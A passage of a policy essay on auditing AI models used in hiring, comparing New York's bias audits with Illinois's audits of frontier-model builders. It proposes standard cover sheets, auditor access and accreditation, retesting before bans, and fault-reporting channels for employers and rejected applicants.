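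Gerchick and colleagues also want audits in a machine-readable format, with the tool's version number, its date of first use and the period the data covers. New York's reports often left these details out. Illinois requires a machine-readable format for builders' own summaries of their risk assessments, but not for the audit report. Builders would be right to resist a fixed list of tests, since it would soon be out of date, but a standard cover sheet would avoid that problem. It could list the model version, how many days of access the auditor had, what the auditor asked for and didn't get, and every deviation found. A competent auditor would need perhaps an hour to fill it in.

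Another recommendation is to publish rules for how an auditor reaches an overall verdict, so that "passed" means the same thing in every report. Illinois's phrase "substantially complied" needs such rules because, without them, one auditor may treat a skipped safety test as a material deviation and another may call it a paperwork error.

### A duty to supply data

*Auditing Work* recommends that future laws spread responsibility between vendors and employers, perhaps by placing audit requirements on vendors. It also recommends legal protection for auditors. A researcher who collects data automatically from a platform may break its terms of service, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes some unauthorised access to computers a crime. An auditor who can't tell which methods are lawful might avoid them all. A safe harbour for auditors would be simpler than one for employers, because it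 would not protect anyone from a discrimination claim.

Illinois grants access to auditors hired by the builder but not to those hired by an employer. An employer that screens résumés with a general-purpose model still can't demand the builder's test results, notice of updates, or continued access to the version it audited.

Answering every customer's auditor separately would be a serious burden for a builder with thousands of customers. A standard package for all of them would cost much less. If it cost $2 million a year to prepare and 10,000 business customers used the model, that would be $200 per customer, far less than most would pay for a single audit. Keeping old versions of the model running is more expensive because they occupy chips that the builder could use for newer models. An old version may also have a known security flaw. Six months' notice before a version is withdrawn, with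 an exception for urgent security fixes, would give employers time to repeat their tests.

Builders also have good reason not to give detailed test results to everyone. A customer may be a competitor, or may want to learn which attacks work. Builders could send version numbers and notices of changes to all customers, and give detailed results only to auditors who have agreed to security rules.

### Accreditation and oversight

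New York's bias auditors need no licence. *Auditing Work* suggests an equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees US financial auditors. It also raises the idea of an ombudsman to settle disputes between auditors and the companies they examine. An ombudsman could have helped the New York auditors who were stuck between a client's legal duty and a vendor's confidentiality agreement.

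Under accreditation, someone other than the builder of a frontier model would decide whether an auditor was competent. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase with a settled meaning in accounting. No comparable standards exist for judging whether a model could help with a cyberattack, so the auditor and builder will have to agree on what the phrase means.

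Accreditation takes years to set up and could leave the market to the first few firms to qualify. Builders would add that a shortage of approved auditors could delay releases. These problems are good reasons to start with provisional accreditation, but they hardly justify letting the client alone choose the auditor. Meanwhile, a regulator could redo part of one in every ten audits, which would give auditors some reason to be careful.

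### What should follow a bad audit

One interviewee in *Auditing Work* thought New York's published audits would still leave a harmed job seeker with an impossible burden of proof. The study recommends that an audit lead to action on its own. Gerchick and colleagues call for clear penalties for missing audits and an agency that visibly enforces those penalties.

An automatic ban after any failed test would go too far for a general-purpose model. A builder would face many tests, and any of them could wrongly fail a safe model. If each of ten independent tests wrongly failed 5% of safe models, the chance that a safe model failed at least one would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Withdrawing a model could also disrupt the work of hospitals, banks and other customers that did nothing wrong.

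Requiring a second, separate test before a ban would greatly reduce the chance of banning a safe model. If the errors were independent, a safe model would fail both tests only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of at least one of the ten doing so would be about 2.5%. The improvement would be smaller in practice because two versions of a test tend to produce similar errors, so the second tester should use a different method where one exists.

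The response could also depend on the fault. A builder with poor records might have 60 days to correct them. If a model gave real help with a biological weapon, the builder should restrict that ability at once, while the retest took place. Builders could complain that strict consequences punish honest testing, since a company that looks for problems will find more of them. Employers have the same incentive not to measure. A law can reduce that incentive by setting minimum tests that every builder must run and by treating problems a builder reports more leniently than problems it hides.

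Gerchick and colleagues accept that many of their ten recommendations would be hard to carry out, and that adopting all of them would probably still not make audits effective. They also suggest rewarding people who find biased behaviour, much as software companies pay bounties for security flaws. Rewards could lead people to faults that neither the builder nor its auditor thought to look for, but outsiders would need a lawful way to submit many test applications to a hiring tool.

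### What an audit of the builder would miss about use

An Illinois audit would not show whether a model favours some job applicants over others, because discrimination in hiring is not a catastrophic risk under the act. A builder could have a perfect report even if an employer's résumé screener built on the same model had an impact ratio of 0.5. New York's hiring audits and Illinois's builder audits measure different harms, so one can't replace the other.

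Adding tests for discrimination to the builder's audit would help, but only partly. The builder's auditor doesn't know each customer's cut-off, applicants or prompt, and Karvonen and Marks showed that details in the prompt can be enough to create a gap between groups.

Cloud computing companies already share this kind of checking with their customers. A cloud company hires an accounting firm to examine its security and gives customers the resulting SOC 2 report, so that they don't all have to inspect its data centres. The report may list controls that only the customer can operate, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. The cloud company's auditor isn't to blame if a customer ignores the list and a break-in results.

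A builder's audit could work the same way. The auditor might report testing one version of the model on 40 hiring prompts and finding no impact ratio below 0.9. The report would also list what the employer still had to do: test its own prompt with its own job advertisements, record selection rates by sex and race, keep logs, and repeat the test after each update. The employer's auditor could start from that report and spend its time on the employer's system.

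Employers should also report faults to the builder, along with the number of uses they checked, and the builder's auditor should examine what the builder did about them. The auditor wouldn't need to read every report. If employers sent 100 reports and the builder ignored ten, an auditor who picked 30 at random would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one of the ignored reports. The auditor should get the reports directly from employers or a regulator, because the builder could leave out the ones it had ignored.

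Employers might fear that a report would be used as evidence against them, and builders might fear bad publicity from unconfirmed complaints. A channel that keeps reports confidential and publishes totals would largely address both concerns. Illinois will run such a channel for critical safety incidents, and members of the public will be able to use it too, but a biased shortlist would not count as a critical safety incident.

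Applicants would still have little part in this arrangement. One interviewee in *Auditing Work* said that a candidate's needs were very different from an enterprise's and that it was not the interviewee's job to satisfy both at once. An auditor paid by a builder is even further removed from the person whose résumé the model rejected. Rejected applicants would need their own way to report a suspected fault, and the employer would have to tell them which model and version had assessed them. New York doesn't require employers to include this in their notices.
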